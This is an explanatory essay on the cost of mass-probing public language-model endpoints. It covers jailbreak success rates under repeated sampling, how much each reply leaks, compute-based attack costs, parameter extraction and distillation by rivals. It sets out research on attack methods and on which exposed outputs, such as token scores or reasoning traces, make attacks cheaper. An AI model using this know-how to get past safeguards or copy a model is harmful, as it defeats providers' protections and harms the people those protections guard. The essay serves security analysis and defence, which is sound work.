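# The economics of mass probing of public language model endpoints

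## What is mass probing, and which costs decide whether it pays?

Mass probing means sending large numbers of automated queries to a public language model for a purpose that its operator forbids. A language model is a program that produces text in response to text. The most capable ones, such as OpenAI's GPT models and Anthropic's Claude, run on computers controlled by the company that sells access to them, called the provider. Customers send queries and receive answers through an endpoint, which is a public address, web page or app, and they usually need only an account to use it. They never receive the model itself. By contrast, anyone can download the parameters of an open-weight model, which are the learned numbers that make it up, and run it without the developer's endpoint.

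Providers' business depends on strangers sending queries, but a stranger with a script can send thousands of them to get past the model's safeguards, copy its abilities or run up somebody's bill. Whether this mass probing is worth doing depends on a few prices, and whether it is worth stopping depends on a few others. Much of the cost of stopping it falls on people who have done nothing wrong.

### How providers sell access

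Programs send queries to a model through an API, an interface made for software, rather than through the web page or app that a person usually types into. The provider usually bills API traffic by the token. DeepSeek's *Models & Pricing* describes a token as a fragment of text that can be a word, a number or a punctuation mark. Providers charge for both the tokens the customer sends and the tokens the model writes, and they charge several times more per token for what the model writes.

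At the top of the market, OpenAI's *Flagship models* lists GPT-6.2 Astra at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the same prices for the model of that name. At these prices, a query of 1,000 tokens (roughly 750 English words) with an answer of 500 tokens costs 2.8 cents, of which 0.8 cents is for input and 2 cents for output. The same exchange costs 0.035 cents, an eightieth as much, with OpenAI's small model GPT-6 Luna, which is priced at $0.10 per million input tokens and $0.50 per million output tokens. Google offers Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite through its API either free of charge or at $0.25 and $1.50.

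| Model | Price per million tokens, input / output | One query (1,000 in, 500 out) | 10,000 queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | $0.028 | $280 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, paid tier | $0.25 / $1.50 | $0.001 | $10 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 / $0.50 | $0.00035 | $3.50 |

These are list prices for a plain exchange, and the actual bill can be higher or lower. Google's output price includes "thinking tokens", the reasoning trace that a model produces before its final answer. If reasoning is billed this way, 5,000 tokens of it at $40 a million would raise the price of the 2.8-cent query to 22.8 cents. Discounts can lower the bill. Anthropic halves its API prices for batch processing, in which a customer submits many requests together and waits for the results. OpenAI also lists half-price rates, and takes 30% or 40% off some models for customers who can wait two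 or eight hours. For input already stored from an earlier query, OpenAI charges $0.40 a million tokens on GPT-6.2 Astra instead of $8. These discounts are meant for honest bulk customers, but they lower the price of a query for everyone.

With a flat subscription, the customer pays a monthly fee, and each extra query costs nothing until the account reaches its rate limit, a cap on how much it may use in a given time. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Go* lists three paid tiers above the free one, at $8, $20 and $200 a month in the United States. Anthropic's *Choosing a Claude plan* lists Claude Pro at $20, also above a free tier, and Anthropic charges $100 for the larger Max plan. Instead of charging per token, Anthropic sets limits that reset every five hours and every week, and gives Max five times the allowance of Pro. OpenAI adds a looser condition, that usage "must be reasonable".

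At 2.8 cents a query, $20 buys about 714 queries through the API, so a $20 monthly subscription is cheaper for heavy users if it allows more queries than that. In a joint advisory of September 2026 on distillation by Chinese companies, three US security agencies, the NSA, CISA and FBI, allege that companies copying American models saved money this way, buying premium subscriptions in bulk and sharing them among teams of developers.

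### What the attacker wants

The best-known aim of mass probing is to get forbidden answers. Providers train and filter their models to refuse certain requests, and a jailbreak is an input that makes the model answer anyway. Vassilev, in a presentation for the US standards institute NIST, calls this misuse and defines it as deliberately circumventing the technical restrictions that a system's owner has placed on its use. Most attempts fail, so probers make many, and the share that work is called the attack success rate. A single forbidden answer may be worth very little, but a universal jailbreak, which works across many forbidden questions, is worth far more because its finder can spread the cost of the search over every later use.

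Ordinary heavy users have little reason to keep asking questions that the model refuses, but security testers do, and their traffic can look exactly like an attacker's. The difference is that testers have permission. Anthropic runs verification programmes that let security teams and life scientists apply for adjusted safeguards. OpenAI sells "Trusted Access" models in the same two fields, including GPT-6 Cyber at $20 and $100 per million tokens, twice the price of its general model GPT-6 Astra. The sample query costs 7 cents on GPT-6 Cyber, which is much cheaper than searching for a jailbreak if the customer can pass the vetting.

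Probing can also be used to copy a model. Model extraction means recovering a model's parameters or behaviour from its answers to queries. The commercially important form is distillation, which means training one model on another's outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) acknowledges that the technique is common and legitimate, since laboratories routinely distil their own models into smaller and cheaper ones. But many providers forbid customers to use it to build a rival. Anthropic alleges that three other laboratories did so anyway, generating more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

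A single query may not reveal that someone is copying a model. A typical prompt reproduced by Anthropic asks the model to act as an expert data analyst and show complete reasoning, which a consultant could also request. The pattern emerged only when variations of the prompt arrived tens of thousands of times from hundreds of coordinated accounts, all aimed at the same narrow ability. An insurer sorting claims also sends thousands of near-identical queries, but it normally does so under its own name and wants the claims sorted. Distillation by the model's owner, or by a customer with the owner's consent, is the authorised counterpart of copying.

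An attacker may also have no use for the answers and send queries only to make the victim pay for needless computation, which is called denial of wallet. This makes little sense against a provider that bills the attacker by the token, because the attacker pays for the computation and the provider may even profit from it. It does damage when someone else pays. On a free tier or a flat plan, the provider pays. If a shop's public chatbot passes visitors' questions to a provider's API, the shop pays. Ordinary heavy use can cost the provider or the shop just as much, but the user has a use for the answers. In an authorised load test, an operator floods its own service to find out where it breaks, and has agreed to the bill beforehand.

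Security bodies classify these attacks differently. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks, separates them by aim. It gives misuse and attacks on availability their own classes and puts model extraction under compromises of privacy. Its index lists extraction only for predictive systems such as classifiers and misuse only for generative ones, a division that looks dated since the distillation disputes. *LLM10:2025 Unbounded Consumption*, guidance from OWASP, a nonprofit foundation for software security, instead traces service failures, financial losses and cloning to one weakness, an application that lets users run excessive and uncontrolled queries. The category remains in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

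OWASP's grouping is useful for setting caps, since one cap limits all these attacks, but it doesn't define what counts as excessive. Anthropic advertises that Claude Fable 5.2 can run engineering work for days and coordinate more than a thousand subagents, which are copies of a model working on parts of the task. One paying customer can therefore produce traffic that only an attacker would have sent a few years ago. So NSA, CISA and FBI advise American AI companies to look beyond raw volume to usage out of proportion to the subscription and new accounts that immediately reach their limit. Even these are only clues, since a start-up might show both on its launch day.

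### The attacker's bill

Whatever the aim, the spending has the same parts:

Attacker's cost = *F* + *N*(*c* + *a*/*b*)

Here *F* is the cost of preparation, *N* the number of queries the attack needs, *c* the price of one query, *a* the price of one account, and *b* the number of queries an account survives before the provider closes it. The fraction appears because an attack of *N* queries uses up *N*/*b* accounts. Probing pays when success is worth more to the attacker than the total cost. An attacker's query budget is the number of queries that their money and the provider's limits permit. If it is smaller than *N*, the attacker will probably get nothing for what they spend.

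Suppose, as an invented example, that an attack needs 10,000 queries at one cent each, that each account costs $5 and lasts for 20 queries, and that preparation is free. The queries cost $100 and the 500 accounts cost $2,500, so accounts make up 96% of the $2,600 total.

With these numbers, the price of computation hardly matters. If the provider cut its prices to a tenth, the attack would still cost $2,510, and on a free tier it would cost $2,500. If accounts lasted for 40 queries instead of 20, the bill would drop to $1,350. Spending on accounts and queries is equal when *a*/*b* equals *c*, which here means an account that lasts 500 queries. Each then costs $100 in total, and if accounts last longer, queries become the larger expense. Real accounts can last that long. Anthropic's totals for the three alleged campaigns work out at roughly 670 exchanges per account, though it is hard to tell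 from an average over so many accounts how soon the company caught any one of them.

Some attackers pay a single price that covers both *a* and *b* because they buy access through a reseller proxy, which the Chinese market calls a "transfer station". The proxy sells access to models through many accounts, and its price has to cover queries, lost accounts and its own margin. Anthropic describes one proxy network that ran more than 20,000 fraudulent accounts at once and mixed model-copying traffic with unrelated customers' requests. Because the proxy spreads its losses over many customers, each buyer gets a steadier price than an attacker working alone would.

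*N* means something slightly different for each aim. For a jailbreak, it is the average number of attempts needed, since one attacker may succeed on the tenth attempt while another fails ten thousand times. That average depends on the model's safeguards and the attacker's skill. For copying a model, *N* is the number of answers needed for a useful training set. Denial of wallet has no fixed *N*, because every query does a little damage. The attacker will continue as long as the damage from one more query is worth more to them than its cost, *c* + *a*/*b*.

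*AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) ranks models by how many dollars an attacker can expect to spend before finding a universal jailbreak, one that works on at least a set fraction of the requests in a field such as chemistry or cyberattacks. This estimate is the product *N* × *c*, calculated from the price of a test query and the share of candidate jailbreaks that work. The query price depends on the token count and the model's API price. In the invented example, the estimate would be $100 and would leave out the $2,500 for accounts, so it is best read as a minimum when the provider is actively trying to ban the attacker.

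A universal jailbreak also increases what the attacker gets for the money. $2,600 is a lot for a single forbidden answer, but the cost falls to $2.60 each if the same jailbreak yields a thousand answers.

### The provider's bill

The provider pays for defence in another way:

Provider's cost = *K* + *Q*(*s* + *f*·*h*)

*K* is the fixed cost of building and running the defence, *Q* is the total number of requests that reach the endpoint, and *s* is the cost of screening one request. The false positive rate *f* is the share of legitimate requests that the screen wrongly flags, and *h* is the cost of one wrongful block in lost business, complaints and wasted time. The term *f*·*h* applies only to legitimate requests, but on a large service these are nearly all of *Q*. Losses from successful attacks are an additional cost.

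In the invented example, the provider receives 100 million requests a day and spends a hundredth of a cent screening each one, or $10,000 a day. If the screen wrongly blocks one legitimate request in a thousand and each mistake costs 10 cents, the 100,000 wrongful blocks add another $10,000 a day. The provider then spends $20,000 a day, before any fixed costs, to guard against an attack of 10,000 queries, which would make up 0.01% of one day's traffic.

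The attacker's cost grows with *N*, but the provider's grows with total traffic, so the provider pays the full $20,000 even on a day with no attackers. If a thousand attackers each ran the $2,600 attack on the same day, they would spend $2.6 million in total, and their 10 million extra requests would add only $1,000 to the cost of screening. A defence that looks far too expensive against one attacker may therefore be worth paying for against a thousand, provided that it holds each of them to 20 queries per account.

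The burden also depends on what the provider charges. In the example, screening and mistakes together cost 0.02 cents per request. That is 0.7% of the revenue from a leading-model query at 2.8 cents, which a provider could easily absorb, but 57% of the revenue from the same query to GPT-6 Luna at 0.035 cents. Unless screening gets cheaper along with the models, the provider of a cheap model has to screen less, screen only a sample, or raise its price.

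Providers partly control the cost of a wrongful block. When Fable 5.2's cybersecurity and biology safeguards flag a query, Anthropic often sends it to a less capable model instead of refusing it. A chemist whose harmless question is flagged then gets a weaker answer rather than none, which presumably lowers *h* even if *f* stays the same.

For some defences, most of the cost is in *K*. *Let Them Steal* (2026) proposes a honeypot for copiers, a store of decoy knowledge on which an attacker wastes queries. The provider builds it once for each subject area, however many queries attackers later send. From this fixed construction cost, the paper derives that the ratio of wasted queries to construction cost grows at least in proportion to the attacker's query budget. The ratio leaves out the terms in *Q*, such as any screening of live traffic and any harm to honest customers who come across the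 decoys by accident. *K* also rises with each subject the provider wants to cover.

The strictness of the screen affects both the attacker's costs and the provider's. A provider can usually close suspicious accounts sooner by accepting weaker evidence, which lowers *b* for attackers and raises *f* for everybody else. Suppose, in the same invented example, that a stricter setting halves *b* to 10 queries and doubles *f* to 0.2%. The change raises the cost of each attack by $2,500, from $2,600 to $5,100, and costs the provider another $10,000 a day in mistakes.

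Whether that is a good trade depends on what the attack is worth to the attacker. An attacker who values success at $4,000 would have paid the old price but won't pay the new one. A company that hopes to save millions in development costs by copying a model will barely notice the difference. The harm from a successful attack may also be far larger than the attacker's gain. A jailbreak worth $4,000 to its finder could do a million dollars' worth of damage to other people, in which case the $10,000 would be well spent if it stopped even one such attack in a hundred days.

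## How many attempts does it take to get past a model's safeguards?

The number of queries *N* that an attacker pays for to get a forbidden answer depends on how often an attempt succeeds. In the simplest case, each attempt succeeds independently with the same probability *p*, and the expected number of attempts is 1/*p*. A sample query to a leading model costs 2.8 cents, so an attacker pays $2.80 on average if one attempt in 100 works, and $280 if one in 10,000 does.

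Individual attackers can be much luckier or unluckier than this. The chance of at least one success in *N* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ

With *p* at 1%, an attacker has a 50% chance of success after 69 attempts and a 63% chance after 100, but needs 299 attempts for a 95% chance and 459 for 99%. A 99% chance therefore requires a budget of about $13, compared with the average cost of $2.80.

### Why a few hard requests matter so much

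Safeguards resist some requests more than others, so estimating the number of attempts from the average success rate can give a figure that is far too low. Suppose an attacker has two forbidden questions, one with a 10% chance of success per attempt and one with a 0.01% chance. The first takes 10 attempts on average and the second takes 10,000, so the mean is 5,005 attempts per question. An estimate based on the average success rate, which is about 5%, would be 20.

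Real models show the same pattern. In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) tried each of 159 forbidden requests up to 10,000 times, stopping at the first success. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, then a leading model, gave a forbidden answer to 0.6% of the requests when asked once in plain form. The attack succeeded on 41% of the requests within 100 attempts, 63% within 1,000 and 78% within 10,000. If all the requests had been equally hard, a 41% success rate within 100 attempts would have meant more than 99% within 1,000.

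Hughes and colleagues found that a power law fitted this slow climb well:

−log(attack success rate) ≈ *a* × *N*⁻ᵇ

Once most requests have got past the safeguards, the left side is roughly the share still blocked. The Sonnet figures at 100 and 10,000 attempts imply that *b* is about 0.28, so an attacker needs about twelve times as many attempts to halve that share. Curves fitted to the first 1,000 attempts predicted the success rate at 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points for text.

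Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, reanalysed the same data and found that the chance of continued failure on each request shrank exponentially with more attempts, as in the formula for a single request. The average across requests falls more slowly, as a power law, because the easy requests succeed early and leave a small group of very hard ones. The paper proves that, under mild assumptions, the average follows a power law with exponent *b* exactly when the density of requests with a tiny success chance *p* is proportional to *p* raised to the power *b* − 1.

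This makes the "expected number of attempts" a treacherous figure. If *b* is 1 or less, the average of 1/*p* over an unlimited supply of such requests is infinite, because the hardest ones keep pulling it up. A real attacker gives up on those. The success rate at a stated budget is therefore more informative, and Hughes and colleagues published it with costs:

| Attempts per request | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Gemini 1.5 Pro |
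|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 49%, $9 | 41%, $14 | 11%, $34 |
| 1,000 | 74%, $87 | 63%, $135 | 30%, $343 |
| 10,000 | 89%, $866 | 78%, $1,352 | 50%, $3,428 |

The costs appear to cover all 159 requests. They include the model that graded the answers but not any accounts that a provider might close. By these figures, the first 1,000 attempts per request on Sonnet succeeded on about 100 requests at $1.36 each, and the next 9,000 succeeded on about 24 more at $50 each. The true gap is probably smaller, because the table's costs rise in proportion to the number of attempts, whereas the search drops each request once it succeeds and so should spend faster at the start.

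When Hughes and colleagues sent a successful input again, it produced a harmful answer only about 20% of the time, so repeating a success takes about five attempts on average. The value of *p* also depends on the technique as well as the model. By adding a second technique, they reached the same 74% success rate on Sonnet with about one twenty-eighth of the attempts.

### Predicting success at budgets nobody has tested

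Testing every request 10,000 times is expensive, so a provider would like to test each one 100 times and extrapolate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) do this in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* by fitting a Beta distribution to the success chances of different requests. From 100 attempts per request, they predicted the success rate at 1,000 with an average error of 1.66 percentage points, against 12.04 for a simple baseline. They also found that one attack on GPT-4.1-mini did worse than another on the first attempt but had overtaken it by the fifteenth. A provider that compares attacks by their single-attempt success rates may therefore prepare for the one that is less effective over repeated attempts.

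Extrapolation becomes riskier if the curve changes shape. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, work published by Harvard's Kempner Institute, propose that the share of requests still unbroken after *N* attempts behaves like

*C* × *N*⁻ᵇ × exp(−*mN*)

Which term dominates depends on *m*, which describes the safest requests. If some requests are arbitrarily close to perfectly safe, *m* is zero and only the slow power law remains, which they call polynomial growth. If even the safest request has some minimum chance of failing, *m* is positive and the exponential term eventually dominates. For example, with *b* at 0.3 and *m* at 0.01, going from 100 attempts to 1,000 halves the unbroken share through the power law, and the exponential term cuts it by a further factor of about 8,000.

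The result assumes that attempts on a given request are independent and that the safest requests become rarer in a particular mathematical way near the limit. It applies to large *N*, not to the first few attempts. In the experiments, a strong attack moved the small model Llama-3.2-3B from polynomial towards exponential growth, but a stronger model, called GPT-Turbo-4.5 in the paper, stayed close to polynomial. If that holds generally, better safeguards both lower *p* and keep the attacker to the slower, polynomial growth.

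Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes both curves. In his tests the exponent *b* rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. He attributes the later exponential phase to the size of the benchmark. Once attackers have succeeded on all but the hardest request in a set of 400, the curve follows that request's exponential alone. A larger set would delay the change. His explanation would also fit the weaker model's earlier switch, since attackers get through the easier requests sooner on a weaker model.

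Biroli fitted his own statistical model to results from up to 100 attempts and extrapolated to 10,000. On two language models, his estimate of the unbroken share was typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while Feng and colleagues' method was off by 1.7 and 1.9. But he tested only open-weight models with 3 to 9 billion parameters, mostly with an attack that requires access to the model's internals. The grading was also unreliable. On one model, people who checked a sample agreed with only 14% of the main automated judge's "harmful" verdicts, compared with 79% of a stricter judge's. His curve had the same shape under both judges, but the absolute success rates differed. A provider has decent support for forecasting to ten times the tested number of attempts, but very little for forecasting to a thousand times that number.

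### What each reply gives away

All these curves treat attempts as independent, but many attackers learn from their failures. One refusal may come closer to an answer than another, and the attacker can use the difference to choose the next query.

Kaneko and Baldwin (2025), in *Bits Leaked per Query*, relate the number of queries to the information in each reply:

*N* ≥ log₂(1/*ε*) / *I*

Here *ε* is the chance of failure that the attacker will tolerate after all *N* queries. If *ε* is 1%, the attacker wants to succeed 99% of the time. *I* is the mutual information between a reply and the success of the attack, or how much seeing the reply reduces uncertainty about success. It is measured in bits, where one bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The formula is based on the idea that *N* replies can supply at most *N* × *I* bits,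 and greater certainty takes more bits.

For *ε* = 1%, the attacker needs log₂(100), or 6.64 bits. If each reply leaks half a bit, that takes 14 queries, or 39 cents at the sample price. At a twentieth of a bit per reply it takes 133 queries and $3.72, and at a two-hundredth it takes 1,329 queries and $37. Making the attack more reliable by lowering *ε* to 0.1% requires 9.97 bits, which adds only about 50% to the number of queries and the cost.

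When the model leaks almost no information, Kaneko and Baldwin estimate that an attack needs roughly 1/*ε* queries instead. An *ε* of 1% requires about 100 queries and 0.1% about 1,000, so making the attack ten times as reliable takes ten times as many queries.

The formula works better as a rule of thumb for scaling than as a strict minimum. If a single reply reveals the whole yes-or-no answer, *I* is one bit and one query is enough, but the formula gives seven for *ε* = 1%. Its result also grows without limit as *I* approaches zero, so it can't produce the 1/*ε* figure by itself. For a leak of 1/200 of a bit and the same *ε*, the formula gives 1,329 queries, while the 1/*ε* rule gives 100.

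Kaneko and Baldwin tested seven models with up to 2,000 queries per attack. The attacks involved jailbreaking the models, extracting hidden instructions and recovering material the models were supposed to have forgotten. When attacks adapted to the replies, doubling the leak roughly halved the number of queries needed, as the formula predicts. Attacks that ignored the replies needed far more queries and gained little from a larger leak.

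Attacks took far fewer queries when the provider showed more than the model's answer. With only the answer visible, they took about a thousand queries. Adding the model's numerical scores for possible tokens cut this to about a hundred, and showing the full reasoning trace cut it to a few dozen. At 2.8 cents a query, an attack would cost about $28, $2.80 or $1, respectively.

Reasoning makes each query more expensive, but hiding the trace still raises an attacker's total cost. A query with 5,000 reasoning tokens costs 22.8 cents whether or not the customer sees them, so a thousand queries with a hidden trace cost $228, while three dozen with a visible one cost about $8. If each account costs $5 and lasts for 20 queries, as in the earlier invented example, the attacker also spends $250 on accounts when the trace is hidden, compared with $10 when it is visible.

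A provider can therefore make attacks more expensive by withholding token scores and reasoning traces, without refusing any more requests. Making replies less random had a similar effect in Kaneko and Baldwin's tests. Withholding this information also hurts honest customers, since developers use the scores to judge how confident a model is and the traces to find out where it went wrong. A provider might reasonably show both to vetted customers but not to new accounts.

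### Counting computation instead of queries

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of two models asked to write a defamatory article. One complies on the first attempt and the other on the tenth. A test that allows ten attempts scores both as 100% unsafe, although the second took ten times the effort. A query count also doesn't show how much work goes into each attempt. One attack may send a ready-made input, while another runs a second model or performs long calculations before each query.

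They therefore measure effort in floating-point operations, a computer's basic arithmetic steps, and count them in TFLOPs, or trillions of operations. Running a model takes roughly two operations per parameter for each token. They add up the operations used by the target, any helper model and the judge that grades the answers, then plot the success rate against this total to find how much computation an attack needs to reach 50%.

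The study covered ten models and three kinds of attack, with at most ten queries per request. The cheapest kind used ready-made templates, the second used a helper model, and the most expensive used gradients, which are calculations on the target's own parameters. Larger models resisted the expensive attack much better than the cheap one:

| Model | Gradient attack, TFLOPs to 50% success | Template attack, TFLOPs to 50% success | Template success within ten queries |
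|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 20 | 8.2 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 174 | 13.4 | 98% |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 400 | 22.8 | 94% |

Some of the increase occurs because a larger model needs more computation to answer anything. On a public endpoint, the provider does that computation and the attacker pays by the token, so a larger model costs the attacker more only if the provider charges more for it. The gradient attack also needs the model's parameters, which providers of closed models don't release. Attackers can run it on an open-weight model and reuse the result elsewhere, but when Ehghaghi and colleagues transferred attacks from a small model to a larger one, the success rate didn't rise above 15%, even with more computation.

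More training didn't always increase the compute needed to break a model. For Tulu 3, an open model whose developers released versions from each stage of training, the template attack needed 9.2 TFLOPs to reach 50% before any safety training. It needed 52.4 after fine-tuning on example answers, but only 25.7 after two further stages. Testing only the middle version would therefore overestimate the compute needed to attack the final one by a factor of two.

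The computation needed also varied by subject. In a version of Qwen3 with extra safety training, reaching 50% took about five times as much computation for harassment, the highest category, as for cybercrime, the lowest, so an average across categories overstates the computation needed for cybercrime. The extra training raised the overall computation needed for the template attack only from 21.2 to 24.5 TFLOPs, and in cybercrime and illegal activities the model yielded more successes per unit of computation than before.

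Ehghaghi and colleagues report the graphics processor (GPU) time for a full run of 200 requests, but no dollar figures. The template and helper-model attacks took half an hour to an hour, and the gradient attack took three to ten hours. At an assumed rental price of $1 an hour, that is at most half a cent per request for the cheaper attacks and 1.5 to 5 cents for the gradient attack. These costs cover ten attempts per request on small models with no separate filters, so they are a poor guide to the cost of attacking a frontier endpoint.

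For public endpoints, the dollar measure in *AI Security Leaderboard* is closer to what an attacker pays. Its *N* is the number of candidate universal jailbreaks tried multiplied by the number of tests run on each. An economical attacker first screens each candidate on a small sample (eight requests per subject in the leaderboard's tests) and tests it further only if it looks promising. At 2.8 cents a query, screening 500 candidates costs $112, while testing every one on 100 requests would cost $1,400.

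### What a jailbroken answer is worth

Success in all these studies means that the model gave a forbidden answer, which may still be wrong. In *The Jailbreak Tax*, Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025) measured how much jailbreaks reduce the quality of a model's answers. Grading real weapons instructions takes rare expertise, so they used biology and mathematics questions with known answers. They made models refuse these questions by instructing them to, by training them further, or by rewording the mathematics problems to sound dangerous. Then they applied eight jailbreaks and compared the answers with those of the unrestricted model.

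The "tax" is the fraction of the original accuracy that is lost:

(original accuracy − accuracy after the jailbreak) / original accuracy

Accuracy is measured only on attempts that the model answered, which keeps poor answers separate from refusals. The losses were largest in mathematics, at up to 92% of the original accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B originally solved 94% of a set of school problems, but the worst jailbreak for that test reduced this to about 8%, a loss of 91%. On the hardest competition problems, it started at 44.5%, and the same jailbreak removed more than 80% of that. Claude 3.5 Haiku, tested on the reworded sums, lost up to 26% of its accuracy. Other jailbreaks barely reduced accuracy, so the loss doesn't come from the safety training itself.

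Nikolić and colleagues found no clear link between how often a jailbreak worked and how much accuracy it destroyed. An attacker who picks the method with the highest success rate may therefore end up with worse answers. If *u* is the share of jailbroken answers that are correct, the expected query cost of a correct answer is

*c* / (*p* × *u*)

where *c* is the price of a query. Take *p* = 1% and *c* = 2.8 cents again. With the original 94% accuracy, a correct answer costs $2.98. After a 91% loss it costs about $33, eleven times as much. Even this assumes that the attacker can recognise the correct answer. That is easy for a sum, but checking a laboratory procedure may cost far more than all the queries.

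In that study, which compared Llama models of 8, 70 and 405 billion parameters, the tax was no smaller for larger models. Newer evidence suggests that more capable models lose less. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a study from Anthropic, tested 28 jailbreaks on five sets of mainly scientific questions. The small model Claude Haiku 4.5 lost an average of 33.1% of its accuracy, while Claude Opus 4.6 lost only 7.7% when allowed its maximum reasoning. The strongest jailbreak reduced Opus's accuracy by only 2%. Weaker models often failed to understand the altered question, which a more capable model could do.

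The loss still depended on the task. Across all the models, it averaged 21.8% on the questions that needed the most reasoning and 12.0% on those that mainly tested recall. In a preliminary test where a variant of Opus 4.6 carried out a task instead of answering questions, a subset of the jailbreaks caused a loss of 40%. For each jailbreak, Zhu and colleagues also tried ten ways of asking and kept the best score, so an attacker would have to use some resources to find the best way.

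A 33.1% loss means that each correct answer takes about 50% more queries, and a 7.7% loss means that it takes 8% more. Zhu and colleagues recommend that developers of frontier models not rely on these losses when they argue that a model is safe to release.

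## What does it cost to copy a model through its public interface?

The number of queries needed to copy a model depends on what the copier wants. Researchers trying to recover a model's parameters have reconstructed small models completely and large ones in part, often for less than the price of a meal. Distillation, which trains a new model on the original's answers, is more useful to a commercial rival but takes far more queries.

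### Recovering the parameters

Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues showed in *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* (2016) that anyone could reconstruct some commercial models almost exactly. Their targets were simple predictors hosted by Amazon and a smaller company, BigML, which returned a confidence score with each prediction. A common type of predictor obeys the equation

log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *β*

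where *p* is the score, the *x*'s are the *n* inputs that the customer supplies, and the *w*'s and *β* are the secret parameters. Each answer gives the customer one equation, and there are *n* + 1 unknowns, so *n* + 1 suitable answers reveal all of them. A model on Amazon that recognised handwritten digits took 650 queries. At Amazon's price of a hundredth of a cent per prediction, that came to about 7 cents.

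Most of a large language model's billions of parameters don't reduce to simple equations. The last layer is an exception because it uses only multiplication and addition to turn the model's internal results into a score for each possible token. In *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model* (2024), Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered this layer from two small OpenAI models, ada and babbage, for under $20. For babbage, that meant 2,048 numbers for each of about 50,000 tokens, or roughly 100 million parameters. They also found the width of the same layer in GPT-3.5 Turbo, then one of OpenAI's main products, and estimated that recovering the whole layer would cost under $2,000.

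In response, OpenAI and Google made the method harder to use, mainly by restricting how customers could adjust and view token scores through their APIs. The commercial damage was probably small, because the last layer can't produce text without the layers before it. A competitor who spent the $2,000 would have learned a fact about the model's design that OpenAI had kept secret, but would not have had a working product.

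### Why a rival pays for answers

Developers train a language model in two phases. In pre-training, the model learns to predict the text in a very large collection of documents. In post-training, it first learns to imitate good solutions (supervised fine-tuning), then attempts problems while a scoring system rewards its successes (reinforcement learning).

Another company's model can supply material for both phases. CNAS's *Adversarial Distillation* (2026), a paper from a Washington think tank that favours stronger action against Chinese copying, lists four things a copier can ask the model for: new practice tasks, worked solutions with the reasoning written out, help removing errors from existing data, and grades on its own model's attempts. Grading is important because, while a simple program can check a sum, it takes a very capable model to judge whether someone has correctly converted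 a large piece of software into another programming language.

These services also differ in price, depending on how much the model writes. At $3 per million input tokens and $15 per million output tokens, submitting 3,000 tokens of work for a 100-token grade costs about 1 cent. Submitting a 100-token question for a 3,000-token solution costs about 4.5 cents.

The alternative is to pay experts to write worked solutions. At $20 each (an invented but modest price), 16 million solutions would cost $320 million and take years to collect. CNAS notes that China's industry for supplying expert-written training data is less developed than America's, which would make a foreign model's answers more attractive there.

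The copier still has a lot to pay for. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, a copy's abilities depend partly on how many answers its makers obtain and partly on how much computing power they have for training. They also need a decent base model to start from and their own machines to run the result. The copy improves mainly in the areas its makers asked about, and it starts to fall behind when the original's developer releases a successor. It may also lack the original's safeguards, because training on answers about programming, for example, doesn't automatically teach it to refuse to help with weapons.

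### Does the copy learn ability or only style?

In 2023 there was a good case that copying was hardly worth the money. Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (2023), trained open models with 1.5 to 13 billion parameters on as many as 150 million tokens, mostly ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged many of the copies' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's. But tests of factual knowledge, programming and problem-solving showed that the copies had closed little or none of the gap with ChatGPT on tasks that the training data didn't cover. They had learned to sound confident and well organised. Using a better base model helped much more than adding imitation data.

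The same study did find that copying a narrow skill was feasible, which is closer to what the accused companies allegedly want. Those companies also start from much stronger base models than the study used. When DeepSeek distilled its reasoning model R1 into smaller models, it used about 800,000 examples, many with long reasoning traces. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that a 32-billion-parameter model trained this way scored 72.6% on a set of competition mathematics problems. The same base model scored 47.0% after large-scale reinforcement learning without R1's examples. This copying was authorised and DeepSeek had full access to the traces, so the result shows what good data can do. A rival working through a public endpoint would usually get worse data.

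Providers of leading models, including OpenAI, generally show customers only summaries of a model's reasoning. *Combatting adversarial distillation*, published by OpenAI in November 2026, describes an experiment on how much a copier loses by not seeing the full reasoning. OpenAI gave programming and defensive security tasks to a teacher model of the same class as GPT-6 Astra. It then trained two students from the same starting model, one on the teacher's full reasoning and the other on the summaries a customer could see. Both students then received light reinforcement learning.

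OpenAI tested them on ExploitBench, which measures how far a model can exploit known flaws in software such as browsers, and on a second security test, SEC-bench Pro. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、AIの「推論」抜き取り対策を公表* (2026), a Japanese news report, gives these scores for the largest reasoning budget, about 520,000 weighted output tokens:

| Test and stage of training | Student trained on summaries | Student trained on full reasoning |
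|---|---|---|
| ExploitBench, before reinforcement learning | 13.9% | 20.3% |
| ExploitBench, after | 26.2% | 36.0% |
| SEC-bench Pro, before reinforcement learning | 1.5% | 13.3% |
| SEC-bench Pro, after | 30.6% | 38.4% |

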